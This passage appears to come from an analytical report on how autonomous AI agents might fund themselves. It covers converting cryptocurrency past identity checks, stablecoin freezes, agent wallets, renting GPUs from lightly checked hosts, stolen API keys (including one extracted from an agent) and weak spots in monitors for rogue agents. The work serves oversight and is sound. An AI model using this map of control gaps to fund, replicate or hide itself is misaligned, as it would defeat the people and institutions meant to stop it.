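Facilitators also have little time to spot a suspicious seller. Hodge notes that no human reviews a payment between its signature and its submission to the blockchain. Banks' usual alerts don't suit these payments either, because a size limit would miss nearly all of them and a limit on their number would flag almost every busy customer.

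Sellers are almost always paid in USDC, which accounts for 99.6% of the value in Hodge's data. Circle could therefore freeze nearly anything they earn through x402.

Spending is easier than in most other channels because the agent already holds the currency that other x402 sellers accept. It can buy data, tools and some model access without going through an exchange. It still needs an off-ramp to buy anything sold only for ordinary dollars.

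## Turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money: identity checks and freezes

An agent that needs ordinary money usually has to sell its tokens to an exchange, which sends dollars to a bank account. The exchange must first verify its customer's identity. For an agent that earns its money on a blockchain, this is often the first time it needs anyone's approval in advance.

### What an exchange does before it pays out

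The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering, and countries turn them into national law. The standards cover firms that exchange, transfer or hold cryptocurrency for customers. Suppose the small example agent has 720 USDC in its own wallet, enough for a month's costs, and wants dollars. An exchange that follows the rules does four things:

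1. It identifies the customer. A person gives a name, date of birth and address and usually shows an identity document. A company must also name the people who own or control it. The agent can't do either truthfully on its own behalf, and the models that AISI tested in 2025 failed a simulated check.
2. It screens the coins. Software traces earlier payments on the public ledger and flags links to thefts, scams or sanctioned people. The makers of this software classify addresses differently, and FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) notes that this makes their results hard to compare. One exchange may therefore accept coins that another rejects.
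3. It exchanges details with other firms. Under FATF's Travel Rule, a firm that sends cryptocurrency to another firm must also send the names of the payer and the recipient. The agent's own wallet has no firm behind it, so the exchange has to ask its customer instead.
4. It reports suspicious activity to the authorities. US rules have long set the threshold for money transmitters at $2,000. Mao and colleagues give $5,000, which is the figure for banks.

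Everyone has to pass the identity check, while the other checks mostly affect people whose money has a suspicious history. Bitcoin that an agent has just mined, or USDC that it earned by selling weather forecasts, has no theft in its history. For an agent that earns its money legally, the identity check is therefore almost the only obstacle to a bank transfer.

### Rules in force and on the way

| Rule | Main requirement | When it applies |
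|---|---|---|
| FATF's Travel Rule | Payer's and recipient's details accompany transfers between firms; countries may relax this below $1,000 | Through national laws, since 2019 |
| EU Regulation 2023/1113 on transfers of funds | The same for transfers of any size; above €1,000, the firm must assess whether its customer controls a self-hosted wallet | Since 30 December 2024 |
| EU Regulation 2023/1114 on crypto markets (MiCA) | Crypto firms need authorisation; trading platforms may list coins with built-in anonymity only if they can identify the holders and the coins' history | Since 30 December 2024, with a transition period that ended on 1 July 2026 |
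| EU Regulation 2024/1624 on money laundering | Firms may not keep anonymous crypto accounts or accounts that obscure transactions, including through privacy coins | From 10 July 2027 |
| US Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations | Exchanges check customers, report suspicious activity and pass on details for transfers of $3,000 or more | In force |
| US GENIUS Act | Stablecoin issuers take on the duties of financial institutions and must be able to freeze tokens | From 18 January 2027 at the latest |

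From 2027, a European rule will bar exchanges in the EU from handling Monero for customers, which matters most to an agent that mines the coin. The rule doesn't stop anyone from keeping Monero in their own wallet.

The GENIUS Act legally requires stablecoin issuers to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to, where freezing was previously a matter of company policy. It also bars exchanges in the US from offering a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will obey such orders.

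All of these rules put duties on firms. FATF doesn't count a company that only supplies wallet software as a crypto firm, and its standards place few explicit duties on people who pay each other directly from their own wallets.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens even when no exchange is involved. A court, a police force or a victim gives the issuer an address, and the issuer puts that address on its blocklist. The tokens stay visible on the ledger, but the holder can't move them. An issuer can also destroy the tokens, and Tether sometimes issues new ones to the victim. The issuer doesn't need the secret key or the holder's name to do any of this.

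FATF finds that most of the illicit activity happens in the secondary market, where people trade tokens without dealing with the issuer. According to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek, FATF suggests that countries require issuers to be able to freeze tokens there and to check customers who redeem them.

Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, while Circle froze about $109 million at 372, according to AMLBot, a company that sells screening software. Tether had roughly two and a half times as many tokens in circulation at the end of that period, but most of the thirtyfold difference probably comes from policy. Tether often freezes funds at the request of police, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing.

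These sums are small compared with criminal use of stablecoins. Chainalysis, cited by FATF, estimates that illicit cryptocurrency transactions totaled $154 billion in 2025, of which 84%, or about $129 billion, was in stablecoins. The two issuers froze an average of $1.1 billion a year, less than 1% of the stablecoin total. The comparison is rough, because that total can count the same money more than once and includes stablecoins from other issuers.

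Freezes can also come too late. AMLBot reported in May 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million after Tether began a freeze but before it took effect. That is small compared with the billions Tether has frozen, so this delay is probably less of a problem than the time it takes someone to notice a crime, trace the tokens and contact the issuer.

The addresses that Tether froze held about $454,000 on average, and those that Circle froze held about $293,000. A few huge balances may dominate these averages, but issuers seem to act mostly against people with far more money than the example agents need. An agent that keeps 720 USDC for next month's bills is unlikely to attract an issuer's attention unless a victim complains.

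An agent could also hold a stablecoin that nobody can freeze. FATF reports that some stablecoins backed by other cryptocurrencies have no freeze function, and that crypto-backed stablecoins as a whole make up about 3% of the market. After Tether froze addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025, FATF warned that sanctioned users might switch to stablecoins that can't be frozen. But fewer sellers accept these, so an agent would have fewer places to spend its money.

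### Uneven enforcement

FATF also examines how well countries apply its standards to crypto firms. Its seventh review (FATF, 2026) covers 149 jurisdictions that it or its regional partners had assessed by April 2026. Only one was fully compliant, while 51 (34%) were largely compliant, 64 were partially compliant and 33 were not compliant. This is a small improvement on 2025, when 29% were largely compliant.

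Countries' own reports are more favourable. In FATF's survey, 83% of the 129 jurisdictions that answered the questions on the Travel Rule had passed a law to apply it, but almost half of those had never taken supervisory or enforcement action under that law. Somewhat more than 50 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network therefore report both a law and some supervisory or enforcement action.

In a FATF survey, 95 of 130 jurisdictions said they require crypto firms to get a licence or register, but assessors found satisfactory requirements in only 59 of 149 jurisdictions. Some countries claimed to have inspected crypto firms although they had never licensed one. FATF didn't verify the survey answers, so the assessments are better evidence.

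More countries now ban crypto firms instead of licensing them. In 2026, 33 of 144 jurisdictions had a full or partial ban, up from 16 of 151 in 2023. FATF worries that a ban may achieve little if nobody looks for firms that ignore it. An unlicensed exchange has no supervisor to make it check its customers.

This unevenness matters because exchanges work across borders, and a lax exchange in one country may accept a customer that a strict one elsewhere turned away. Marino and Juels mention exchanges with weak checks as one reason controls at off-ramps fail. But an exchange pays out dollars to a bank account, and the bank must itself identify the account's owner. An agent would need to find weak checks at both the exchange and the bank, or a person willing to receive the money.

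### The Bybit theft

One large theft shows how much the controls can achieve when stolen coins are publicly identified. On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit announced the theft within hours and investigators published the thieves' addresses, so exchanges around the world knew to watch for the money.

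Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published regular updates on what had happened to it.

| Date in 2025 | Days after the theft | Frozen | Still traceable | Investigators had lost track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 11 | 3% | 77% | 20% |
| 20 March | 27 | 3.54% | 88.87% | 7.59% |
| 21 April | 59 | 3.84% | 68.57% | 27.59% |

Exchanges, issuers and others froze about $44 million in the first 11 days, but only about $12 million more over the rest of the first two months. Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*, a consultancy's summary of FATF's 2025 review, says that 3.8% of the money had been "recovered". This matches Zhou's figure for frozen money, so "recovered" may not mean that Bybit had got the money back.

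Investigators could still trace more than two thirds of the money after two months, but they couldn't stop the thieves from moving it. Almost everything stolen was ether or tokens tied to it, and ether has no issuer that could freeze it. Tether froze about $181,000 worth of its own tokens within days. A public ledger shows where stolen money is, but to freeze it, someone who controls the asset or the account has to act before the thieves move it again.

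The case only partly shows what would happen to an agent. The thieves had years of experience and the backing of a state, which an agent would lack. But they also had to move more than a billion dollars while the whole industry was watching, unlike an agent that robs an obscure contract. The case also doesn't show how identity checks would affect honest earnings, because a customer can fail those checks even when nothing is wrong with the coins.

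### Agents inside verified accounts

Exchanges' identity checks, like those of job platforms, establish who opened an account but not who operates it afterwards. Mao and colleagues point out that the current rules assume a human account holder. They ask who the customer is when an agent makes the payments: the person who deployed it, the company that supplies the model or the developer of the agent software.

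People could lend or sell their accounts before AI, but large companies now openly offer to let agents use verified people's accounts. Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June 2026. A user connects an existing Coinbase account and decides how much freedom to give the agent (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). OpenAI followed in November with a wallet for payment cards, which *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the first to require a security check for every purchase by an agent.

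The table compares these two products with two wallets for agents that hold stablecoins.

| Product | Money the agent can use | Limits | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | The user's Coinbase balance | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours; up to 5 USDC per x402 payment; no withdrawals | x402 payments appear on the public ledger |
| Coinbase's separate agent wallet | USDC in a wallet the user controls | Caps per payment and per session; the agent can pay only x402 services | Time, signer and counterparty |
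| Circle's agent wallets | Stablecoins in a wallet the user controls | Caps per day or month; lists of allowed and blocked addresses; sanctions screening | Transfers appear on the public ledger |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user's payment card | The user approves every purchase | What the user allowed the agent to buy |

Coinbase enforces the limits in Coinbase for Agents on its own servers, so neither the agent nor someone who tricks it can change them. But if the user sets no limits, orders have no cap. When the product launched, users couldn't set a maximum trade size, though Coinbase promised that option "soon".

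The ban on withdrawals is the most important limit for an agent trying to cover its own costs. The agent can trade, but it can't send the profit to its own wallet. The only exception is x402 payments of up to 5 USDC each to data or search providers on a list that Coinbase controls. Five payments of the maximum size would exceed the small example agent's daily costs, but none of the providers that Coinbase names rents out servers. The account holder therefore decides what happens to the agent's earnings.

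Coinbase says it monitors these payments like others on its platform. This monitoring may detect a payment to a sanctioned address, but it doesn't show whether the account holder wanted the payment. In Coinbase's tests, Claude asked the user to confirm an order before placing it, while ChatGPT placed it straight away. The model and its software, not the exchange, therefore determined whether a human saw the order before it was placed.

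With the separate wallet, by contrast, the user signs in by email and Coinbase doesn't hold the money. Only the user can raise the limits, add funds or send USDC to an address of their choice. The payments company Eco describes the log in the table. Circle's *Agent Wallets* offers similar controls and checks each transfer against sanctions lists before it reaches the blockchain, which is earlier than an ordinary freeze.

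ChatGPT Wallet involves a human most directly in the payment. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one. The approval is good evidence that the account holder, or at least someone with access to their phone, agreed to the purchase.

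OpenAI doesn't expect this to last, and wants users to be able to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on amount, category or time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports similar plans for spending caps and merchant restrictions, and says that coding agents might eventually buy computing power this way. The record would then show that a person had set a limit at some point, but not whether they knew what the agent bought.

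Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Fraud-detection systems sometimes reject an agent's purchases even when its user has approved them. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention companies to make such rejections rarer, which would help honest users but also make automated purchases look less unusual.

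These limits apply only to an agent that connects through the product. If an account holder lets an agent use the ordinary website, the exchange sees a verified customer and applies that customer's normal limits. The new products may improve oversight by separating an agent's activity from its user's, but they do little about a person who knowingly acts as the account holder for an agent.

### How much depends on the off-ramp

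Marino and Juels accept that off-ramps are a point of control, but they suggest that the spread of stablecoins may reduce the need for exchanges, because people can spend stablecoins directly.

Extending the break-even condition slightly helps to weigh these views. Let C be the agent's daily costs and s the share of them it must pay in ordinary money. Whoever converts the agent's cryptocurrency keeps a share f of it.

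Income needed = C × (1 − s) + C × s / (1 − f)

Suppose a person with a verified account converts the agent's money and keeps 30%. If all the agent's suppliers want ordinary dollars, the small example agent needs about 34 dollars a day instead of 24, and the large one needs 714 instead of 500. If half the costs are payable in stablecoins, they need about 29 and 607 dollars. If all the costs are payable in stablecoins, they still need only 24 and 500 dollars.

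If nobody will convert an agent's cryptocurrency at any price, the agent can keep running only if it can pay every essential bill without ordinary money. An agent that can buy everything except a server with USDC is no better off than one that can buy nothing with it, because it needs all of its inputs to run. Blocking conversion therefore keeps most of its effect until the last necessary supplier accepts stablecoins, and then loses nearly all of it.

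There is little evidence on how close the economy is to that point. FATF describes North Korean organisations using Tether's USDT to buy and sell military equipment and raw materials such as copper, without first turning it into ordinary money. But FATF says data on wider use of stablecoins for purchases is limited. It also cites the European Systemic Risk Board, which suspects that most demand for stablecoins comes from trading in other cryptocurrencies rather than from payments.

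An agent needs far fewer kinds of supplier than a person or an army does. Model inference is already the largest category of x402 purchases, so the small example agent may be able to avoid exchanges long before stablecoins are common in shops. Avoiding them is harder for the large agent, which needs a host that will rent it eight data-centre GPUs for cryptocurrency.

Direct payment doesn't remove every control. A host that accepts USDC will probably want to convert some of it to dollars to pay its staff and electricity bills. If the coins come from a known theft, the host's exchange may reject them or ask questions, which gives the host a reason to screen its customers. An agent's honest earnings wouldn't cause this problem.

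Circle can also freeze the agent's USDC before it reaches the host. As more sellers accept stablecoins, power over the agent shifts from exchanges to issuers. This might make it easier to stop a known criminal, because a few issuers can freeze tokens wherever the holder keeps them, but it would make it harder to stop an agent that nobody has noticed.

### Who answers for an agent's money

If an agent works inside someone's account, the product's terms usually make clear who is responsible for its actions. Coinbase makes the user "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising what the agent does. That settles responsibility between Coinbase and its customer, but not necessarily between the customer and anyone else the agent harms.

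Mao and colleagues propose a more general way to divide responsibility. The person who deploys an agent would pass an identity check linking their legal name to the agent's digital identity. The company that runs the infrastructure would monitor payments and report suspicious ones. The agent would count as an automated process with no legal duties, which fits current practice, since no country licenses AI agents as financial institutions.

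This would work for agents on a platform such as Coinbase. It would work much less well for an agent with its own wallet, because there may be no company that handles its money. FATF's exemption for wallet software means the software's developer usually doesn't have to monitor anything either. The deployer could skip the identity check, and nobody would be in a position to insist on it.

Qu and colleagues consider what should happen when an agent causes harm and nobody can find its operator. One option is to give the agent limited legal personality, similar to a company's. A victim could then sue the agent, and a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance. They see a practical benefit in having a stable target that can own assets and bear duties, but they warn that people could use such an agent to avoid liability. Someone could launch a fraudulent agent, take a share of the income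 and leave the victims to sue an agent that holds only 50 dollars.

They therefore prefer to attach the obligations to the agent's assets, so that authorities could freeze or seize its funds without first deciding whether the agent is a legal person. People who helped deploy the agent or profited from it would remain liable, especially if they had left out legally required safeguards.

US law already has a similar tool in civil forfeiture, where the government sues the property itself and doesn't need to convict its owner. In 2020 the government brought such a case against about 69,370 bitcoin, then worth around a billion dollars, that a hacker had taken from the illegal marketplace Silk Road. A court order alone would not have moved the coins, but officials had identified the hacker, who agreed to hand them over.

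If an agent has no known operator, the authorities may have nobody to negotiate with, so their options depend heavily on which asset the agent holds. If it holds USDC, a court can order Circle to freeze it. If it holds bitcoin in its own wallet, the authorities must obtain the key, for example by seizing the machine that stores it, or wait until the agent sends the coins to a company they can give orders to.

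Even a successful seizure pays victims only what the agent still has. If the small example agent keeps a month's costs in reserve and causes 100,000 dollars of damage, its victims would recover less than 1% of their losses. Compulsory insurance or a bond could cover more, but an unregistered agent would have neither. The seizure would still leave the agent unable to pay its next bill, so its main benefit may be preventing further harm.

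## Paying for computing power

To avoid exchanges and banks, an agent needs suppliers that accept cryptocurrency for a model to call or run, a server for its own program, and storage. The small example agent, at $24 a day, can probably do this already, but the large one, at $500 a day, has fewer suppliers to choose from.

### Four kinds of supplier

| Supplier | Usual payment | Identity check | Price | Scale |
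|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | Card or invoice | Payment and contact details, more for large orders | About $7 per H100-hour at Microsoft's 2025 list price | Many thousands of GPUs, but new accounts can rent few or none |
| Smaller GPU hosts | Card; some take cryptocurrency | Varies from contact details to company records | $2.73 per H100-hour at Massed Compute in October 2026 | Usually from one GPU to a few hundred |
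| Resellers of model access | Card; some take cryptocurrency | Usually light, stricter for some models | Per token; about $1 an hour for a cheap model in constant use | Limits on requests |
| Decentralised GPU markets | Cryptocurrency | Usually only a wallet | Set by bidding | Hundreds of GPUs on a network such as Akash |

Large cloud providers are the hardest for an agent to use. If a customer pays by card, a bank has already identified somebody, even if the provider does few checks of its own. New customers also start with a low quota for data-centre GPUs, often zero, and have to ask for more. At $7 an hour each, eight H100s would cost $1,344 a day, nearly three times the large agent's budget.

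Smaller hosts compete mainly on price. Those that accept cryptocurrency often use a payment company that converts the coins to dollars and may screen them for links to thefts, so a host can know almost nothing about its customer even when the payment company knows a fair amount about the coins.

A reseller of model access holds accounts with many model providers, forwards its customers' requests and adds a fee. Qu and colleagues name two resellers that accept cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. A 5% fee would add $1.20 a day to the small agent's costs, much less than the $10 a day the agent would lose if a helper converted all its income to dollars and kept 30%.

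On a decentralised market, customers post jobs on a blockchain and the owners of computers bid for them. The customer puts a deposit into a smart contract, which pays the winning bidder as the job runs. No company has to approve the customer or the payment. But these markets are small. If Akash, one such market, had 500 H100s available, they would support 62 large agents. The owner of each machine can also end the job.

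### Calling a model or running a copy

The company that serves a model sees every request and can revoke a customer's key in seconds. It can also require customers to identify themselves. Since 2025, OpenAI has required government identification from organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models through its API. If a customer buys access through a reseller, either the reseller or the model's provider can refuse service.

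Many companies serve the same open-weight model. If one closes an agent's account, the agent can take its prompts and records to another. Being refused service does much more damage to an agent that relies on a closed model from a single developer.

An agent that runs its own copy of the weights doesn't need any of these companies, but it needs much more hardware. The memory required for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes 500 gigabytes. One machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the model with some room for the text it is processing.

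A model with ten trillion parameters would take up 5,000 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it would need at least eight such machines. They would cost about $4,000 a day at the large agent's price of $2.60 per GPU-hour. At 8 bits, the model would need at least 16 machines, which would cost about $8,000 a day.

### The US proposal to identify cloud customers

US law requires banks to identify their customers but puts no similar general duty on cloud providers. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The idea goes back to an executive order President Trump issued in January 2021, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means rented computing power, storage and networks.

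Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* describes three parts:

- US providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a written customer identification programme, similar to a bank's KYC check.
- Commerce could restrict or ban access to US cloud services for particular foreign persons, or for people in particular countries.
- Providers would have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with malicious hacking.

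The proposal would cover a wide range of companies. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the proposal's definition of IaaS, which includes any service on which customers can run software they choose. US providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers complied.

Commerce thought many providers already collected the necessary information. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* suggests this may be "a pious hope". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, objected in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that the proposal was too broad.

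In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF questioned whether the checks would catch the right people. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that went undetected for a long time partly because it used valid accounts. ITIF also worried that the paperwork would take staff away from finding attacks.

Commerce stopped taking comments on the proposed rule on 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final one. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed it as under consultation in spring 2026.

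The proposal also drew on President Biden's October 2023 order, which required reports on foreign use of US cloud services. The government repealed that order in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, so Commerce could probably still finish that part of the proposal.

Even a finished rule would leave large gaps for the example agents:

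- The duty to verify identity covers foreign customers. A provider would have to work out who is foreign, but a US resident who opened an account for an agent would face a lighter check.
- A company that only sells calls to a model doesn't let customers run their own software, so the small agent's main supplier would probably fall outside the definition.
- The reports concern training. An agent that runs a finished model doesn't train anything.
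- A host outside the US that doesn't resell American services would have no duties under the rule.

The rule would help most with the large agent, which needs a whole machine with eight GPUs. Many of the companies that rent these machines out are American, and the rule would require those companies to refuse any customer they couldn't identify, whereas now they can just take the money.

### Export controls on remote access

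The US has since looked more closely at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, regulate remote access to controlled chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did not count cloud services as exports at the time. An earlier version had failed in the Senate. The new one was pending in the Senate Banking Committee in spring 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

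In the meantime, BIS has used its existing powers to put conditions on chip sales to China. One condition, in a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" KYC checks so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security went further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

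"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $47,000 a day to rent. The large example agent's eight GPUs are about 1% of the threshold. The rule therefore wouldn't require, and wasn't designed to require, a host to treat the agent differently from any other small customer.

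The rule could still affect smaller customers. A data centre that builds a system for checking customers' ownership may decide to use it on everyone, because this is simpler than guessing which customers will grow large. Whether data centres do this will matter more to a self-funding agent than the text of the rule.

### Could anyone stop the purchases?

AI safety researchers were arguing about this well before the current rules. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, May 2024) called for a non-proliferation treaty to prevent AI systems that could copy themselves, obtain resources and adapt without human help. Segerie thought open-weight models made the problem urgent, because it would be too late to act once such systems had spread.

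In the discussion that followed, one side thought the danger was overrated. They argued that it is hard to stop an agent from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop it from buying computing power with the proceeds. An agent running many copies would also be easier to detect. And it would have far less hardware than the leading AI companies, so it would fall further behind them as they improved their models.

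The other side replied that nobody keeps track of most GPUs. People can buy gaming cards in shops and rent data-centre chips from many companies that ask for little identification. A few machines use too little power to stand out, and if many small groups of copies operated separately, the police would have to find each one. This side didn't expect rogue agents to obtain even 5% of the world's GPUs. It claimed only that shutting them all down would be difficult.

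One participant had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before, enough for three large example agents, without any KYC check. This is one anecdote from 2024, and the participant didn't mention how they paid. It shows that a host may not check identities, but it doesn't show that an agent could have done the same, because if the participant used a card, a bank knew who they were.

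The supply figures support the second side's view that small operations can survive. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had sold about four million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. One large agent needs eight of them, or one in every 500,000, and the small agent doesn't need to rent a GPU. Nearly every host that takes cryptocurrency would have to check its customers to keep the large agent from renting any, and US law doesn't currently require this.

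Both sides' claims about scale are well supported. Five percent of those Hopper chips is 200,000, and renting them at $2.60 an hour each would cost about $12.5 million a day. Hackers stole an average of $5.4 million a day from all cryptocurrency projects in the first half of 2026, so even an agent that got all of that money could afford fewer than half of those chips. The most generous estimate of independent trade through x402 is $2.2 million a month, enough to rent about 1,160 GPUs. Lack of income would therefore limit a population of agents long before a shortage of chips to rent did.

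Imperfect checks also help, because closing accounts raises an agent's costs, just as shutting down copies does. Hosts that take cryptocurrency usually want payment in advance, and an agent may lose its balance when a host closes its account. Suppose the large agent always has three days' rent, $1,500, on deposit. If it loses this deposit once a month, its costs rise by $50 a day, or 10%. If this happens every three days, its costs double to $1,000 a day. Few of the income sources so far could cover even $550 a day, so hosts may be able to bankrupt the agent without keeping it out completely.

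"Easy to stop" is therefore too strong a description of the situation in December 2026. It might become true of large agents if hosts had to check identities, but it is unlikely to become true of small ones. The two sides also disagreed about how much small agents matter. Some participants feared that rogue agents would make it harder to deliberately slow AI development, since they would carry on while the companies paused. Others answered that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue agents.

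### Stolen access

An agent can also get computing power without paying for it, for example by using a stolen API key, the password that lets a program use a company's models and charges the use to the key's owner. The evaluator METR lost about $600,000 worth of model use through a stolen key in March 2026. A researcher there had put an application for running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. AI had written much of the application, and a bug silently switched the login off. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the site and got one of the agents to reveal its API key.

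The attacker used the key for three weeks, at an average of about $28,600 a day, which would cover the costs of 57 large example agents or almost 1,200 small ones. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. METR doesn't identify the attacker, and nothing in its account suggests that the attacker was an AI acting alone.

METR missed the theft for several reasons. Its evaluations regularly use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange error messages, so staff had learned to ignore both. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding the usage limit. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

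A small software company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026, somebody used its Google API key to run up a bill of $82,314 in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The company asked Google to reduce the bill, but Google had not done so by early March.

The thief was spending about $1,700 an hour, assuming a steady rate. A hard limit of $1,800, ten times the company's usual monthly spending, would have stopped the theft after little more than an hour. The same rule would have been far less useful at METR, where ten times normal spending could have been millions of dollars.

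Stolen access to computing power is worth more than an agent could earn through most honest channels, and the agent doesn't have to earn, hold or spend money to get it. But it rarely lasts, because the provider can cancel a stolen key as soon as its owner complains. The agent also still needs somewhere to run its own program. A stolen key for a model doesn't let the agent run its own copy of open weights. That would take access to somebody's GPUs, and the owner might notice, as with illicit cryptocurrency mining.

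METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and started monitoring for unusual use. It has also cut down on meaningless alerts, which may help as much as adding the new ones.

### Watching for unusual purchases

Qu and colleagues suggest that governments and companies look for agents by how they buy computing power. Monitors would watch for "anomalous patterns of autonomous resource provisioning", such as a program that keeps opening accounts and renting machines without human involvement. They also propose extra costs for fully automated customers, and tests that distinguish people from software in sensitive situations.

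Honest customers automate their purchases too. An online shop's software rents more servers when traffic rises and returns them at night. A research group may start hundreds of machines for an experiment and shut them down an hour later. More and more developers let AI agents rent servers for them, so a test that detects software buyers would flag many supervised agents.

Detection is even harder when such agents are rare. Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, ten of which are agents without a sponsor. A monitor that catches 90% of such agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag nine agents and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be right. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged only one honest customer in 10,000, it would still raise about 100 false alarms while catching nine agents.

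These numbers are invented, since nobody has published error rates for this kind of monitor, but they show why a provider couldn't close every account that looks odd. Closing an account over a false alarm could take a hospital's booking system or a shop's website offline. The provider could instead ask the account holder to confirm the purchase, but this, like a mining alert, helps only if the account holder isn't sharing the agent's profits.

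Combining signals should reduce false alarms. New accounts that pay only in cryptocurrency, rent eight GPUs and run them day and night are a much smaller group than automated customers in general. But the group would still include some start-ups and researchers. It wouldn't include the small agent, which buys tokens from a reseller and rents one cheap server.

A provider also needs a reason to act on an alert. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario of how self-copying AI might spread, a cloud provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency and works out that a very capable AI is behind them. The provider expects that if it reports this, the authorities will confiscate the machines without compensation, so someone there copies the model and sells access to it instead.

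Hosts have a real incentive not to report an AI customer, although the scenario isn't evidence of how they behave. The large example agent would pay its host about $182,000 a year and, if it paid in advance, would be a better customer than many humans. A host with no legal duty to identify customers would lose that income by reporting the agent and gain very little. A reporting duty would change this only if it came with penalties for hosts that deliberately ignored such customers, or with some assurance that hosts wouldn't lose their equipment by reporting honestly.
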